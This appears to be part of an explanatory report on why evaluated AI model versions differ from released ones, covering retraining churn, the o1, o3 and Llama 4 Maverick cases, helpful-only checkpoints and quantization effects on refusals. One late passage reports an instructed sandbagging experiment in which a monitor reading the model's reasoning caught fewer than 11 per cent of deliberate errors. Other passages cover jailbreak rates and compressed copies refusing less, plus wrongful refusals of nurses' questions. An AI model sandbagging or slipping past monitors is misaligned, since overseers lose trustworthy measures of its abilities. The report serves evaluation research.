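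Suppose the development and production models give different answers to 12 per cent of questions. If retraining the development model changes 11 per cent of its answers, the production model is about as close to the original as a retrained copy is. If retraining changes only 3 per cent, something besides chance has probably changed the production model's behaviour.

The baseline should repeat the stages of training that separate the two models. If a production model comes from the same pretraining run as the tested model, the right comparison is with repeated post-training. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the correlation was 0.811 for separate pretraining runs and 0.984 for repeated safety training, so a correlation of 0.85 would be normal by the first baseline but alarming by the second. The developer also needs to question the same model twice to see how much of the difference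 comes from randomness in its answers.

*Safety for Whom?* treats the large effects of its training data as real because they far exceed the differences between its two seeds, and cautions against relying on small effects. But two runs give only one measured difference, so they can easily make a recipe look more stable than it is.

Research on models' internal workings has often not compared changes from training with the variation between repeated training runs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) surveys recent claims that reinforcement learning changes what happens inside a model, and reports finding none backed by this comparison. It cites a study by Nasermoghadasi in which the strongest of 146 internal features in one analysis ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds. A researcher with a single run could have mistaken that feature for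 a consistent effect of the training.

A small gap relative to the baseline does not show that the production model is safe. If the training recipe is unstable, the baseline will be wide, and a dangerous change could fall within it.

### What one extra training run reveals

A second run can also show which answers are likely to change. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) tested this in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, using nine chemistry datasets with tasks such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. They drew random samples from the same training data and trained a small network on each. Accuracy differed between two such networks by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of the predicted labels changed.

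Changes of this size could affect which molecules a laboratory tests. On one dataset, two networks' lists of the ten most promising molecules barely overlapped, although about 89 per cent of the listed molecules were correct choices. When one class was much rarer than the other, predictions for the rare class were two to four times as unstable, so an average churn rate can understate the risk for rare cases.

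Prastalo and Jablonka then ranked the predictions by how much the networks disagreed. When the ranking used one extra training run, a chemist who reviewed the top 30 per cent would find 48 to 83 per cent of the label changes seen across ten runs, depending on the dataset. Ranking with all ten runs raised this to 58 to 100 per cent. The paper's introduction gives the higher range for a single extra run, but this does not match its detailed results. The ten-run range overstates how well the ranking works, because the same runs were used to rank the predictions and to count the changes.

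Another option is to rank predictions by the model's uncertainty, measured by how evenly it divides probability between the possible answers. This needs no second run, but it worked less well on every dataset. The top tenth of predictions contained 21 to 47 per cent of the changes when ranked by uncertainty and 25 to 60 per cent when ranked by disagreement between runs. On one dataset the two were less than a percentage point apart. An extra run is therefore most worthwhile when training takes little compute and a changed answer has serious consequences.

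Watson-Daniels and colleagues similarly tested whether retraining could predict the effects of future updates, using data on incomes, credit and mortgages. They trained several networks on the current data and noted which cases the networks disagreed about. When they added or removed 5 per cent of the data, these cases included 73 to 85 per cent of the predictions that changed. When they doubled the data, the share was 47 to 68 per cent. Retraining on current data can therefore identify most of the predictions that a small update will change, but it misses many of the changes after a large one.

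### Do larger models converge?

Most of these experiments use small models. Larger models should disagree less if they are more accurate, because the upper bound on churn falls as accuracy rises. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16 per cent of ImageNet images, while pairs of the larger and more accurate BiT models still disagreed on 6 per cent.

However, the BiT models all began from the same pretrained checkpoint, and the work of Chang and colleagues suggests that shared pretraining makes models much more alike. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of shared pretraining. The larger BiT models also still disagreed on 25 per cent of images in ObjectNet, a test with everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 51 per cent for ResNet-50.

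There is little evidence on how the size of language models affects agreement between separately trained ones. Among models trained separately on the same data, Chang and colleagues found correlations in refusals of 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at a billion, which is at most a slight trend. Models that shared only their design and safety training still had a correlation of 0.779, so separately trained models have in common much of what determines a refusal.

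Convergence is most plausible where there is one correct answer and training rewards it. Two strong models will both give 102 for 17 × 6. They are less likely to agree on whether to answer a borderline medical question, because several policies could score equally well in training. Making the models larger does not remove this underspecification if the tests and rewards never distinguish between those policies.

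### Training models to agree

Developers can also reduce churn during training. In co-distillation, they train two copies at the same time, add a penalty when the copies' predicted probabilities differ, and then keep one copy. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' version reduced churn between separate ImageNet runs from 15.2 to 11.5 per cent and raised accuracy from 76.0 to 76.7 per cent. Training took twice as much computation, but running the finished model took no more.

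In a related method, Prastalo and Jablonka trained two networks on different samples of the data and averaged their predictions. This reduced churn by a median of 65 per cent and accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. Ordinary ensembles, whose networks all learned from the same sample, had no consistent effect. They average out differences caused by the seed, which were the problem at Google, but here the differences came mainly from the data.

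The strength of the penalty matters. The setting that worked well elsewhere lowered accuracy by 7.1 points on one dataset and by 26 points on an image task with a pretrained network. A much weaker penalty avoided this drop on the image task and still reduced churn.

These methods make future runs more alike but do not tie them to a model already in use. For that, a developer can train the new model partly on the old one's predictions, as Airbnb did with its search rankings. In its simplest form, training then minimises:

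error on the correct answers + λ × disagreement with the old model

A larger λ gives more weight to agreement. The drawback is that the second term penalises every change, including corrections.

Suppose the old model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 wrong. A new model retrained freely would correct 60 of those mistakes and make 50 new ones, for an accuracy of 91 per cent and churn of 11 per cent. A new model trained with a very large λ would copy the old one, so churn would be zero and all 100 mistakes would remain. The best result would be to keep the 60 corrections and avoid the 50 new mistakes, for an accuracy of 96 per cent and churn of 6 per cent. Some churn is therefore necessary for improvement. Prastalo and Jablonka point out that churn does not distinguish a model that is consistently wrong from one that is consistently right.

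The developer could apply the penalty only where the old model was right, but this requires correct answers, which nobody has recorded for many chatbot requests. If the old model wrongly refused nurses' questions about drug doses and nobody had noticed, training the new model to agree with the old one would teach it to refuse them too.

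## o1, o3 and Llama 4 Maverick: published results from versions that were not released

Retrained copies of a model differ by chance, but a developer can also deliberately change a model between testing and release. In three cases between December 2024 and April 2025, widely quoted scores came from a version that the public never received. The tested version of OpenAI's o1 was probably weaker than the released one. For OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the tested version did better than the released one on the test each model was best known for.

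### o1: safety tests on an earlier checkpoint

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. It also published a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and safeguards. On several tests in the card, o1 did worse than o1-preview, the trial version that customers already had. The analyst Dylan Patel assumed the scores described the released model and suspected that OpenAI had compressed it too much or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the tests had used an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions, and that the released model beat the preview in every way that mattered.

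Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, collected this exchange and accused OpenAI of publishing safety results under the name of a model it had not tested. The complaint is strongest for the tests of dangerous abilities, which OpenAI ran under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Roon defended the use of the earlier checkpoint by saying that such tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, rather than to show off what it can do. But a checkpoint weaker than the released model is poorly suited to that purpose, though a stronger one would have been acceptable. If the threshold for concern is a score of 50 and the checkpoint scores 40, a released model that is 15 points better would cross the threshold without anyone noticing.

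Mowshowitz claims more in the post's title than the exchange supports. Roon's remarks covered the Preparedness tests and a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. Mowshowitz assumed that OpenAI had also run its refusal and jailbreak tests on the earlier checkpoint, and was unsure which version some of the outside testers had used. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which parts of the card described the released o1, and which, if any, described o1 pro, a more powerful version sold alongside it. Two days later, OpenAI had not given a substantive answer.

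The AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom found a similar weakness in the version of o1 they tested before its release. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, this version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. It still solved only 50 per cent of the UK institute's software engineering tasks, while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 67 per cent. The institutes warned that a version better tuned for tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1.

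METR, an independent evaluator, had similar difficulties. According to the card passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR judged about 70 per cent of the failures it saw to be probably spurious, for example because the model had misused its tools.

Faults like these matter most in long tasks, where one bad command can end the attempt. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a set of ten-step tasks, but at each step has a 5 per cent chance of making a formatting error that ends the attempt. It will avoid such errors through all ten steps about 60 per cent of the time, so it will score about 36 per cent. If further training cuts the chance of an error to 1 per cent, the score rises to about 54 per cent, although the model has learned nothing new about the tasks. A developer could reasonably describe such training as a small improvement in instruction following, even though it would make the earlier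 results badly out of date.

Testing an earlier checkpoint probably did not change whether OpenAI could release o1. The system card rated the model a medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. Mowshowitz thought the released version might deserve a medium rating in more areas but would have been surprised by a high one. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated medium. With a model closer to the limit, the same mistake could have led OpenAI to release a model its rules forbade.

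### OpenAI's case for keeping earlier results

OpenAI set out its reasoning more formally for its next reasoning model. OpenAI (2025), in the *o3-mini System Card* of 31 January, listed two checkpoints, a "near-final" one and the one it launched. They shared a base model, and the launched one had had "small incremental post training improvements". Three kinds of evidence came from the near-final checkpoint:

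- Expert testers compared its answers with those of o1 and GPT-4o, without knowing which model had written which. They found it about as safe as o1 and safer than GPT-4o.
- Members of the public tried to jailbreak it in a contest that opened on 4 January. Their attacks succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time, against 1.9 per cent for o1 and 4.0 per cent for GPT-4o.
- People took part in two tests of how persuasive it was.

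OpenAI ran all its other tests on the launched checkpoint and judged that the risk ratings based on the earlier work "remain valid". This division is practical because OpenAI can repeat an automated test overnight, while a contest or a study with human subjects takes weeks to arrange. If it started those again after every adjustment, it might never finish.

The card does not include a measurement of how much the two checkpoints differed. OpenAI had automated jailbreak tests and could have run them on both. Similar results would have made it more plausible that the human testers' findings still applied, and a large difference would have been a reason to bring the testers back.

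The shared base model gives some reassurance that the two versions behave alike. Chang and colleagues found that models from one pretraining run refuse nearly the same requests after separate rounds of safety training. However, they repeated the same training in a different order, whereas OpenAI gave o3-mini additional training. Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless extra training can make a model more willing to meet unsafe requests. Testing is therefore needed to tell whether a change is "small" for safety purposes. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have formal procedures for deciding when a modified product still counts as the tested one, but OpenAI relied on its own judgement.

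Still, readers could learn clearly more from the o3-mini card than they had been able to work out about o1. They could tell that the contest result was the one that might not apply to the launched model.

### o3: two sets of scores on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models did very badly for years. GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024.

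In December 2024, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, published results for an early version of o3. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a score of 76 per cent with six attempts sampled for each puzzle and 88 per cent with 1,024. Sampling 1,024 attempts used about 172 times as much computing power and, at the prices that ARC Prize later applied, cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for six.

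OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) then gave results for the released model on the same set of 100 puzzles:

| Version of o3 | Setting | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 76% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 88% |
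| Released, April 2025 | low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | high reasoning effort | no valid score |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The preview's lower score was about 76 per cent, and the released model's higher score was about 53 per cent. With 100 puzzles, these scores have standard errors of about 4 and 5 points respectively, so the 23-point difference is roughly three and a half times their combined standard error. Missing answers do not explain the gap either. At medium effort, o3 returned nothing for seven puzzles, which ARC Prize marked as wrong, but even if all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60 per cent.

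At high effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 per cent of those right, or about 30. This figure isn't comparable with the preview's 88 per cent, because the 37 puzzles were easier than the full set. ARC Prize found that the answers returned first were more often correct, and that weaker models were also less likely to solve the puzzles it left unanswered. Depending on how the model would have done on the other 63, its score on all 100 could be anywhere between 30 and 93 per cent. ARC Prize kept these runs off its leaderboard.

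ARC Prize listed five differences between the two versions:

1. The released o3 was a different model from the preview.
2. The preview handled only text, while the released model could also take in images.
3. The preview had used more computing power to answer than OpenAI made available with the released model.
4. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 data. It had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark, though that model had probably met some of the puzzles on the public internet.
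5. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other product uses.

The fourth item can sound worse than it was. ARC Prize's December post gave the figure as 75 per cent of the public training set, which is narrower than the later wording. The scores above came from a separate set of 100 puzzles, held back to detect models that had only memorised the public ones. The preview had therefore trained on puzzles of the same kind, but neither post suggests that it had seen the answers to the test.

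### Why nobody can divide up the gap

All five differences were introduced at once, so outsiders could see only their combined effect. ARC Prize said in December that it had not tested a version of o3 without the ARC training, so it could not tell how much that training had contributed. After the release, customers could vary the reasoning effort, but they could not get the preview, train it differently or run the released model with 1,024 attempts' worth of OpenAI's computing power on the same terms as before.

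The two versions' compute settings are also not directly comparable. "Low compute" for the preview meant six samples per puzzle, while "low" for the released model meant less reasoning before it answered. Both versions scored 12 points higher with more compute, the preview when moved from its lower setting to its higher one and the released model when moved from low effort to medium. Unequal compute therefore probably explains part of the difference between their scores, but these results are not enough to estimate how much.

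Even testing one difference at a time might not settle the matter, because the effects can depend on one another. Suppose the ARC training and the extra computing each add 5 points alone but 25 together, because extra attempts mostly help a model that can identify a good one. A tester who starts with the weaker model and adds the training first will attribute 5 points to the training and 20 to the computing, while adding them in the opposite order will reverse those figures. OpenAI would have had to test the combinations to find such an effect.

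The cause of the gap affects how well the released o3 is likely to perform on other tasks. If the gap came mostly from practice on ARC puzzles, the released model might be as good as the preview at everything else. If it came from computing power, a customer might be able to recover the lost performance by paying for more. If tuning for chat damaged the model's reasoning, the damage could also appear in tasks on which nobody had compared the two versions.

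The preview's scores accurately showed what OpenAI's technology could achieve with a lot of computing, but they were a poor guide to how the released model would perform. ARC Prize handled the change well. It put a notice at the top of the December post on the day OpenAI released o3, and published new results six days later.

### Llama 4 Maverick: a rating for a chattier version

Meta's case involved a different sort of test. LMArena, later renamed Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected share of the votes between them is:

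1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53 per cent.

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. It advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, which it attributed to "an experimental chat version". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that rating was above GPT-4o's and slightly below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users then noticed that the downloaded model behaved differently from the one on LMArena. Interconnects' *Llama 4* complained that the Arena entry was "just a different model", and that Meta had slighted its community by not releasing the version behind its main result.

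LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version had ranked second, but when LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

A fall of 30 places can make the difference between the versions look larger than it is, since dozens of models can have similar ratings. Style alone probably does not explain the fall. LMArena also calculates a ranking that statistically removes the influence of features such as length and formatting, and in that ranking the experimental version dropped only from second to fifth. Either the adjustment missed much of what voters liked about the style, such as its tone, or the two versions also differed in other ways.

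A Meta spokesperson, quoted by AINews, described the experimental version as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". The spokesperson added that Meta often tries several variants and was now interested in how developers would customise the open one. The spokesperson explained how there came to be two versions, but not why Meta announced the open one with a rating earned by the other. The announcement accurately labelled the rated version an "experimental chat version", but readers who noticed the label would not have known what it implied for the model on offer.

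Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving Meta on poor terms, but Meta's own announcement confirms that at least one score came from a separate version.

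Mixing results from different versions can make a product look better than any model the company has. Suppose one variant scores 90 on mathematics and 70 on conversation, and another scores 70 on mathematics and 90 on conversation. If the developer publishes the best score on each test, customers will expect a model that scores 90 on both, though neither variant does.

### What LMArena changed

LMArena already had a rule that should have covered Maverick. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published a policy that limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could download, or use through a programming interface or as a service. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the policy as LMArena expected companies to, and should have made clear that it had customised the experimental version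 to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to update its rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the private testing of undisclosed variants on the site and the selective reporting of their scores. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that LMArena published results only for publicly available models. It acknowledged that larger laboratories submit more models because they develop more.

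Submitting many variants gives a company a statistical advantage even when all companies have equal access, because the highest-rated of several equally good variants leads only by luck. If a company released its highest-rated variant, the rating would probably fall when new voters judged it, even if the variant was unchanged.

The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses both problems. A company that wants a score listed shortly before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it has evaluated the public version. Companies may still test several anonymous variants, but Arena marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

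The new votes protect better than the written confirmation because they come from people using the released model. The confirmation depends on the company's honesty, and on someone noticing if it is false. Maverick's users could compare the two versions because they had downloaded one of them. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, as o1 did, outsiders would have to infer a mismatch from its answers.

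### How OpenAI's later cards identify what it tested

By 2026, OpenAI's system cards distinguished between more versions and test conditions than a reader of the o1 card would have expected. A single model name in them can cover several versions or test conditions.

Older models keep changing after their results are published, which complicates comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the new models with recent snapshots of earlier ones, and warns that the figures may not match those in previous cards. OpenAI had done the same in the o3-mini card. After publishing the o1 card, it had trained GPT-4o to put OpenAI's instructions above those of users, and the o3-mini card gave GPT-4o's results after that training. Anyone who compared GPT-4o's scores across the two cards would therefore have been comparing two different versions of the model. Using the latest snapshot helps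 customers choose between current models, but makes it harder to check whether an old card's figures were right.

OpenAI also deliberately tests under different conditions from those of the product. It ran the main content-safety tests in the GPT-5.6 card without the product's filters and monitors, so that the filters could not hide any bad behavior by the model. These tests use difficult conversations, and OpenAI cautions that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

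OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, identifies the version behind many individual results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release checkpoint of Astra, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. The pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8 per cent on a virology test. On a test of reproducing published biological AI models, the helpful-only checkpoint reached 83 per cent of the published performance. Both results appear under the name Astra, and without the labels a reader could attribute them to the same version. The account of SecureBio's work does not explain how the pre-release checkpoint differed from the model that OpenAI launched, a question that the o3-mini card at least tried to answer.

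Outside testers can't always tell whether customers will get the same system they tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. The institute noted that if this continued after release, it could undermine monitoring that relies on those summaries. The uncertainty was about the service through which the institute accessed the model, so testing the same weights that customers would use would not have resolved it.

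A published score can also change even if the model hasn't changed. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the original test wrongly. It recorded the correction in a dated change log, along with updates to its alignment tests. Without the log, customers who saw the new scores might have suspected that OpenAI had replaced the model.

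### Helpful-only versions: a bound instead of a likeness

Developers sometimes test a version that they know is unlike the product. A model that refuses questions about dangerous viruses may still have the knowledge to answer them, and a determined user may get past the refusals. To measure that knowledge, the developer trains a helpful-only version, which OpenAI's o3-mini system card calls "pre-mitigation". This version comes from the same base model as the product, but its post-training teaches it to answer even unsafe requests. OpenAI does not release it in products.

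The helpful-only version is expected to refuse less often than the released model. The argument is that safety training makes a model less willing to help but doesn't add any ability, so the helpful-only version can do everything the released model can, at least as well. If the helpful-only version cannot design a pathogen, the released model shouldn't be able to either, even after a successful jailbreak. OpenAI applied this reasoning cautiously to o3-mini and gave the released model the same risk ratings as the helpful-only version.

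The alternative is to test the released model and correct for its refusals. Let S be the share of all questions that it answers correctly, r the share that it refuses, and q the share of the refused questions that it would have got right if it had tried. Its real ability is then:

S + r × q

A refusal hides q, the chance that the model would have answered correctly. The uncorrected score counts every refusal as a failure (q = 0). In the Astra card, OpenAI counts every refusal as a success (q = 1) for its tests of practical laboratory knowledge. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. Testing a helpful-only version measures q directly, but on a different model.

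The choice can decide whether a model passes. These are Astra's results on four tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help a novice to create a known biological threat:

| Test | Warning threshold | Uncorrected score | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
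| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The correction changes only the verdict on tacit knowledge. Astra answered 38 of that test's 60 questions correctly. Counting its 16 refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes raises the score to 54, which is above the threshold. Leaving those 16 out, as SecureBio would do, gives 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, which is also above it. The uncorrected score would have suggested that Astra was well below expert level, when it may simply have declined to answer. But counting every refusal as a success can overstate its skill. OpenAI notes that some of Astra's large increases on these tests mostly reflect more refusals rather than more skill.

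### Where the bound fails

For more advanced biological abilities, which OpenAI trains its models to refuse to help with, the Astra card gives results for both the released model and a new helpful-only version:

| Test | Warning threshold | Released model | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on the protein SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
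| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |
| Picking out proteins that bind to a target | 30% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The helpful-only version did slightly better than the released model on two tests and the same on one. On the SHP2 test it did worse, although it was supposed to give an upper bound on the released model's performance. OpenAI reported the higher of the two results in its table for that test, and both were well short of the threshold. But if the threshold had been 0.38, a developer who tested only the helpful-only version would have missed that the released model exceeded it.

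The card does not explain the SHP2 result. It may be due to chance, since two equally able models will rarely get identical scores. In that case the helpful-only version might still be at least as able on average, but a single run of it would not give a reliable bound, and OpenAI would need repeated runs to know how much margin to leave. Alternatively, the released model's post-training may have taught it something useful that the helpful-only version missed. Even if safety training adds no ability, the rest of post-training could, since it is partly meant to make a model better at its work.

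A helpful-only version may not give an upper bound on the released model's capabilities if it is made too early. If a developer makes it in March and improves the main model until May, the released model may overtake it, and the developer will have repeated the mistake made with o1. The two versions also need similar tools and computing power. The o3 preview gained 12 points from extra computing without any change in its weights, so testing a helpful-only version with six attempts per question does not give an upper bound for a product that makes a thousand.

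OpenAI warns that all its capability results are lower bounds on what a model could do, because better prompts, more training or longer attempts might bring out more. A helpful-only score can still be meant as an upper bound on the released model's score under the same test conditions. It is also a lower bound on what a skilled and patient person could get out of the model with better methods, which is what matters most for a catastrophic risk.

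These methods also all assume that the model tries its best on the questions it answers. A model could instead sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. To check whether it would notice, OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor had caught nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags of its own accord, but it does mean that OpenAI probably could not rely on catching a model that did. Removing a model's refusals would not help, because deliberate wrong answers look like ignorance.

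Tests of a helpful-only version can bound what a model is able to do, but not how often the released model will lie, exceed its instructions or refuse a legitimate question. Those tendencies depend on the post-training that differs between the two versions. For example, the released model may refuse a nurse's question about drug doses even if the helpful-only version never does. To measure such behaviour, the developer has to test the release candidate itself, or a version that it has shown to behave in the same way.

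## Compressed copies and different servers: changes made after training

Compressing a model or moving it to different servers can change its answers, even without further training. Both are common with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because many of the companies that sell access to these models did not help make them.

### How rounding can change a word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, often the most probable one. The scores come from multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the results. Quantization rounds the weights, so it changes the scores slightly.

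At 4 bits, each weight must take one of 16 values. Suppose these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the model is choosing between "can" and "cannot":

| Word | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "can", original | 0.24, 0.33, 0.14 | 0.24 + 0.66 + 0.42 = 1.32 |
| "cannot", original | 0.16, 0.27, 0.18 | 0.16 + 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.24 |
| "can", rounded | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.1 |
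| "cannot", rounded | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.4 |

Rounding changed no weight by more than 0.04, but the original model picks "can" and the compressed copy picks "cannot". In a real model, thousands of weights contribute to each score, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. Practical methods also choose the 16 values to fit each small group of weights. The chosen word therefore usually changes only where two words already had close scores. But each chosen word becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed word can change the rest of the answer.

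### Flips and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Developers used to check a compressed copy mainly by its accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six quantization methods to chat models of the time and gave the copies seven standard tests. Accuracy stayed within 2 per cent of the original and so did not reveal that up to 13.6 per cent of answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They call these changes flips. Measuring churn, which also includes changes from one wrong answer to another, would have raised their figures by 20 to 40 per cent.

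Compression corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils because models tend to assign less confidence to their wrong answers. On one test, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's top two options averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 per cent of this model's right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones.

Suppose the original gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right. At those rates, the compressed copy changes 30 right answers and about 53 wrong ones. Each changed wrong answer moves to one of the three other options, so about a third of them, or 18, should become right by chance. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers flip between right and wrong.

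Flips were more common on harder tests and in smaller models, and copies with more flips tended to write worse. In a test of open-ended conversation, GPT-4 gave the original Llama 2 70B 7.4 out of 10 and the compressed copies between 6.8 and 7.2. One copy, when asked to begin a story with a given sentence, left the sentence out. Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a warning that two models differ, but accept that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely matches the test.

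Flips require questions with known answers. Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, works on any text, because it compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token. If P is the original's probability for a token and Q is the compressed copy's, the formula is:

KL = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and testers then average the result over many positions in a text. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. In the example above, the scores give the original a 52.0 per cent probability of "can" and 48.0 per cent of "cannot", while the copy's probabilities are 42.6 and 57.4 per cent. The divergence is:

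0.520 × ln(0.520/0.426) + 0.480 × ln(0.480/0.574) ≈ 0.018

A larger divergence does not always mean that the two models pick different words. If the original had given "can" a probability of 99 per cent and the copy had given it 92 per cent, the divergence would have been about 0.052, nearly three times as large, but both would still have picked "can".

Published figures for KL divergence are hard to compare. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models and counted how often the most probable token changed. The count grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so halving the number of changed tokens meant cutting the divergence to about a quarter. But the same divergence could mean up to four times as many changes for one model and text as for another.

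Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, was a better guide. In the example, it is 0.094 for the changed word and 0.07 for the unchanged one. Across Felicio's copies, it nearly equalled the share of tokens that changed, although it worked less well on computer code for two of the models. Felicio also compared pairs of results from different models or texts where one copy changed at least 10 per cent more tokens than the other. KL divergence ranked 11 per cent of these pairs the wrong way round, and total variation 1 per cent.

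### What compression does to refusals

None of these measures shows whether the changed words matter. A copy could write "big" instead of "large" a thousand times without harm, but changing "I can't" to "Sure" once could lead it to explain how to make a weapon.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined whether compressed copies that still write well also still refuse harmful requests. The study covered 45 copies of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. In ten copies, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while the main quality score changed by no more than slightly over 2 points. These ten were concentrated in certain formats. GGUF is a family of formats popular on personal computers. AWQ and GPTQ are methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

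| Format | Copies tested | Quality held but refusals fell |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 4 to 8 bits | 22 | 0 |
| GGUF, 2 or 3 bits | 12 | 3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 |

The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by more than 8, so a company that checked only quality would probably have approved it. The count of ten depends on how refusals are measured. By an AI judge's count, no 3-bit copy's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, so at least one of the ten would have fallen short of the study's 10-point threshold. But some of the AWQ and GPTQ copies changed by more than 50 points by the judge's count too.

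Compression can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies in two tests. In the first, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. The copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content for 24.2 per cent of requests, up from 18.0 per cent for the original. In the second, the models received jailbreak prompts and began their own answers. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent, down from 45.0 per cent for the original. It also seemed to refuse more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it was not simply safer. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

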